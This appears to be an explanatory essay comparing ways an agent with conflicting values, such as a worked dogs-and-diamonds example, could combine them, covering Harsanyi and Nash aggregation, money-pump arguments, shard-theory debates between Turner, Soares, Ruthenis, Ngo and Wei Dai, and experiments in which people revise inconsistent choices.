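However, the result of multiplying depends on the fallback, which is what she gets if she doesn't decide. Suppose she already has a job that scores 0.4 for diamonds and 0 for dogs. Nash's rule multiplies the gains over the fallback, so p now gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and q gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and she takes p. The fallback doesn't change which option has the higher sum, since subtracting it lowers both totals by the same amount.

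### What adding and multiplying assume

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding the values together. He assumed that a gamble's worth, both by each value and by the woman's overall preference, is the probability-weighted average of the worth of its outcomes. He also assumed that she is indifferent between two gambles if they are equally good by both values. Her overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the two values.

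The proof starts from the fact that options with the same two scores are equally good to her, so her overall utility can depend only on those scores. A coin toss between p and q has a score on each value equal to the average of the two jobs' scores, and its overall utility is the average of the two jobs' overall utilities. The same is true of every other gamble. Her overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the two scores, plus a constant that doesn't affect her choices.

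Harsanyi's theorem needs no fallback, but it doesn't supply the weights, so someone still has to compare the strengths of the two values. If the weights add up to 1, she takes p when the weight on diamonds is above 4/9 and q when it is below.

Nash's 1950 theory doesn't require this comparison. He asked for a bargain that the parties couldn't both improve on, that treats parties in identical positions the same, and that doesn't depend on the units of either party's utility. He also required that removing bargains the parties would have rejected not change the result. Only the bargain that maximizes the product of the parties' gains meets all these conditions. The theory still requires a measure of how much better one option is than another according to each value, so rankings aren't enough here either.

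When two people bargain, the fallback is usually clear because either can walk away. It is less clear when a woman's own values conflict, because they all belong to the same person. One candidate is whatever she does while the conflict remains unresolved. That would favour a value that already controls much of her behaviour, just as the existing job that scored 0.4 for diamonds moved her from q to p.

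Nash's theory also allows gambles, and the best one here gives her p with probability 1/8 and q otherwise. Its average scores are 0.5625 for diamonds and 0.45 for dogs, and their product is about 0.253, slightly above q's 0.25. She therefore prefers the gamble to either of its outcomes. This can't happen under Harsanyi's assumptions, because they make a gamble's value the average of its outcomes' values, which can't exceed the highest of them.

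*Conceptual problems with utility functions* gives the Ultimatum Game as a standard case with no clear way to choose. One player proposes a division of some money, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. Many divisions are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player can gain unless the other loses. Jobs p and q are both Pareto optimal for the woman's two values, so she can't choose between them just by avoiding waste.

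### Utility as a yardstick

In a forum reply that appears to be his, Turner argues that avoiding waste will still change an agent a great deal. In his example, the agent's dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs while it is at work, so it ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds. The dog-shard and the diamond-shard would both do better without the daydreaming. Turner expects a wide range of shard-based minds to settle into maximizing expected utility if they have enough time and can modify themselves.

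He considers this a mild claim, because he thinks of utility as a "yardstick" the agent makes for its own use. The shards would reject a utility function if they foresaw that maximizing it would fill the universe with tiny objects that only technically counted as dogs and diamonds. The agent also wouldn't spend much computation on situations it never expects to face. The result would be a rule of thumb for making nearly Pareto-optimal decisions in the situations that matter.

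Suppose daydreaming reduces job q's scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.4. Both of the woman's values favour stopping, and their rankings are enough to show this. But once she has stopped, she still has to choose between p and q, and Turner's argument doesn't cover that choice.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about decision theory and AI, asked Turner why the agent wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function that fully represented both values, since this would prevent conflicts even in situations the agent hadn't foreseen. He also worried that the shards, which needn't be very clever, could choose a bad function, and that competition might force an agent to become more of an optimizer before it was ready. How well Turner's yardstick works depends on the foresight of the shards that approve it.

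### Pennies for apples

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines a common argument that sophisticated agents probably maximize expected utility. According to the argument, if an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss, and sophisticated agents probably wouldn't accept such trades.

The man who wants fruit after lunch and a candy bar when he is hungry is easy to exploit. After lunch he would pay a penny to swap his candy bar for an apple, and before dinner he would pay another penny to swap back. If he kept trading and never ate either, he would lose two pence a day.

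Once he notices this, he could decide always to prefer the apple or always to prefer the candy bar, or he could keep both preferences and refuse to trade. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so it need not lose anything by having these preferences.

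The woman could behave similarly by accepting a trade only if it lowers neither value's score. She would keep whichever job she was offered first. But when there are several trades, this rule can leave her worse off on both values. Suppose one trade would raise the diamond score by 0.3 and lower the dog score by 0.1, and a later one would do the reverse. She would refuse each trade, although accepting both would raise each score by 0.2. If she can foresee both trades, she has a reason to commit to the pair, which is a step towards the conclusion in the post's alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

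Yet this doesn't settle her choice of job. She would accept both trades with any weight on diamonds between 1/4 and 3/4, and some of these weights favour p while others favour q. The need to avoid losses can push her towards some exchange rate between dogs and diamonds without determining which one.

Grace (2021) discusses Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground could be maximizing a function that rewards exactly those twitches. A prediction of utility maximization therefore rules out some behaviour only if it limits what the utility function can be about.

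*Contra "Strong Coherence"* accepts that an agent with shards for dogs and diamonds may learn to make sensible plans, but denies that this gives the agent one utility function for all contexts. If values are influences that vary with context, and reinforcement strengthens or weakens them, strong coherence looks like an "anti-natural form". This argument gives better reason to expect values to keep depending on context than to expect wasteful behavior to persist. An agent can stop wasting time, for example by no longer daydreaming at work, and still have values that are stronger in some situations than in others.

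### Loud and quiet values

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that an agent's present values are much help in predicting the values it will have after reflection. He argues that the outcome is very sensitive to how the agent resolves conflicts between its values.

One of his examples resembles the drowning child. Most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, but someone might still drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. On reflection, that person could decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or decide that they care too much about people in front of them. Either change would make their values more consistent.

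In another example, someone loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels quietly uneasy about it. Soares says we can't conclude that the enjoyment will survive reflection just because it is stronger. This is a serious problem for any model that treats reflection as adding up present strengths. If mocking gets a score of 1.0 from enjoyment and −0.1 from unease, the sum is 0.9, so under such a model the mocking continues.

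Bargaining gives the quiet value more power, but how much depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the values don't agree. If the fallback is not to mock anyone, the unease blocks any agreement to start, because such an agreement would leave it worse off. If the fallback is to carry on mocking, the enjoyment blocks any agreement to stop.

The most obvious way for the unease to win is for the person to decide they don't want to be someone who enjoys this. Neither calculation represents that decision, which is a judgement about the enjoyment itself. To include it, a model has to evaluate having a particular value, as well as evaluating what to do.

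Soares criticizes Turner's proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds. He expects training to produce shards for things merely associated with diamonds, such as glittering objects, and others for things like understanding the world. He thinks Turner's discussion of reflection shows only that the AI will be able to tell that it has shards, and gives no reason to expect it to settle on diamonds. Turner can reply that the diamond-shard would oppose any settlement it foresaw would harm it, but this protects the shard only if it is good at predicting the settlement's effects.

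### Is a fear of spiders a value?

Scores can be added or multiplied only if the values provide them. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, thinks that many shards don't, because they are reactions to situations. A person has to interpret these reactions as goals before she can include them in her plans, and several interpretations may be valid.

His examples include someone who feels intense fear on seeing a spider. She may regard the fear as an unwanted instinct or as evidence that she dislikes spiders. Suppose a therapist offers to make her comfortable around them. If the fear is an unwanted instinct, therapy is good for her. If avoiding spiders is one of her values, therapy could be bad, because she would end up near them more often. Whether the shard counts for or against therapy therefore depends on how she interprets it.

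Ruthenis describes a similar choice about moral habits. A person who grew up learning that certain acts are wrong may treat the habits themselves as her values and become a deontologist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Or she may treat them as ways to make people happy and become a utilitarian.

Ruthenis thinks a planner in the mind revises conflicting values, aiming to satisfy the shards' preferences, weighted by their importance. He infers this partly from how quickly people can change. Someone who has given to local causes since childhood may stop after hearing an argument for utilitarianism. A new utilitarian shard should be too weak to outweigh such an old one, so Ruthenis concludes that deliberation can sometimes bypass the shards. Such a quick change is hard to reconcile with an account in which reinforcement alone determines a value's influence, though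 a defender of that account could say that the argument activated an old shard for being consistent or for helping people.

In Ruthenis's account, the planner can also interpret its own interpretations. Someone who becomes alert on hearing crunching noises in a forest at night might conclude that she wants to avoid an ambush. From this and her other reactions to danger, she might then conclude that she wants to avoid death. She can then prepare for dangers that don't resemble the one that formed the original shard, and ignore the noises if she knows the forest has no predators.

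Ruthenis expects this process to continue until the agent has one overall goal, although the goal may have several terms. He accepts that values for diamonds and ice cream, for example, might not merge into anything simpler. The agent would then have to work out how to trade them off. The form of each term would also still be open, since an ice-cream shard might support having as much ice cream as possible or having no more than a thousand servings.

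Turner disagrees with Ruthenis and has questioned why a planner should take control away from the shards when more general shards could direct the planner. If Ruthenis is right, a formal model needs a separate process that assigns goals to shards. If Turner is right, the shards active during reflection help determine the interpretation, so a person may interpret her fear differently when she has just seen a spider.

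### Broader values and coalitions

Ngo (2023) describes value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The woman might decide that she cares about dogs because she cares about animals. This would extend her concern to pigs and chickens, but it could also weaken her attachment to dogs, since she might do more good by giving up her dog and spending the money on farm animals. How far she goes depends on how much she wants simpler values and how much she wants to keep the ones she has, and neither ranking of the two jobs contains this information.

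Ngo's later proposal, from 2025, treats an agent as a coalition whose parts have an incentive to represent their preferences honestly. Summing the parts' scores can instead give them an incentive to misreport. If the woman's dog value could report 0.7 for job q instead of its true score of 0.5, q's total would rise to 1.2 and she would take q. This matters only for parts that can act strategically, as the planning shards of the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle might.

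On *ricraz's shortform*, a page of Ngo's short posts, Turner mentions two attempts to close the gap he concedes between simple shards and shards that negotiate. One of his applicants had suggested a way to study negotiation, and Turner was working on pseudocode for how a shard-based agent might plan reflectively. Pseudocode would be an advance because the word "negotiate" can make the gap easy to miss. In *danger of suggestive terminology*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, endorses an old warning about programmers who label part of a program "goal" or "understand" and then read too much into the label.

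### Values that last

Wei Dai also objects that utility functions are the only representation of values we know to be reflectively stable. An agent that maximizes a utility function would want to keep it and to build other agents that share it. We don't know what agents with other kinds of values would want in the long run.

In the dogs and diamonds example, if the woman adds her scores, she has a reason not to start multiplying them, because she would then take q, which totals 1.0, instead of p, which totals 1.1. If she already multiplies, she has a similar reason not to start adding, because she would then take p, with a product of 0.10, instead of q, with a product of 0.25. Both rules are stable in this choice, so she can't use stability to choose between them.

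A woman who multiplies starts by choosing a gamble that gives her p one time in eight and q otherwise. If she gets p, she reconsiders and would rather have q, and if she gets q, she would slightly prefer to gamble again. She can avoid this by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it whatever the outcome. A woman who adds doesn't need this commitment, because she prefers p both before and after any gamble.

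Another participant in the discussion with Wei Dai was willing to accept something like that commitment. They wanted a theory in which an agent could strictly prefer a mixture to either of its outcomes, and said reflective stability had led them to reject utility in the usual sense. So people who agree that stability is essential can disagree about whether it favours utility functions.

According to *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, one practical reason for the emphasis on utility is that researchers lack good formalisms for goal-directed systems that meet weaker conditions. Completeness, for example, is a strong assumption. The economist Robert Aumann showed how to do without it, but the utility function is then no longer unique. Suppose the woman prefers one job to another only when every weight on diamonds between 1/4 and 3/4 favours it. She then has no preference between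 p and q, and no single weight describes her preferences.

In a reply, someone who appears to be Pope agrees that reflection in learned systems is a major open question, but rejects the idea that an agent should reach a point after which its values never change. People don't seem to work that way. This answers the demand for perfect stability, but not Wei Dai's worry about what an agent's values will become in the meantime.

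### Showing people their mistakes

In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested what people do when they see that their choices conflict with rules they want to follow. They first asked participants which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully. The rules included IIA and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict as it was. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

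Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball surveyed 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments. They then showed the students where their answers conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, in steps small enough for each conflict to be obvious, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with every axiom except one related to regret.

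These results support Turner's expectation that agents will remove some of their inconsistencies when they notice them. They also suggest that not every conflict between choices reflects contextual values the person wants to keep. A modeller who fitted several rankings to the students' first answers would have included some choices that the students later took back.

But someone who wants consistent preferences can reach them in more than one way. Suppose a participant prefers lottery A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can satisfy transitivity by reversing any one of these choices, and each reversal puts a different lottery at the top of her ranking. The restaurant customer could satisfy IIA by ordering chicken from both menus or steak from both. He might also have a good reason to keep both of his original orders. The experiments therefore don't answer Soares's objection, which is about which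 consistent values an agent will end up with.

How the experimenters present a conflict may also affect the outcome. Asking someone to reconsider can suggest that she made a mistake, although Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced this pressure by letting people give up the rule instead. Both experiments were about lotteries or investments, where the main concern is money. No participant had to weigh enjoyment against unease, or decide whether a fear was a value.

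Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, have raised the related concern that the result could depend on accidents, such as someone's mood when she heard an argument. Defenders reply that reflection could have many results without being arbitrary, and that most of them might be good. For example, either job is better than none by both of the woman's values, even though the two values differ on which job is better.

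Researchers could test how much such accidents matter by giving people the same conflict and arguments but varying the order of the arguments. If people with similar initial values reached different conclusions depending on the order, those values wouldn't be enough to predict the revised ones.
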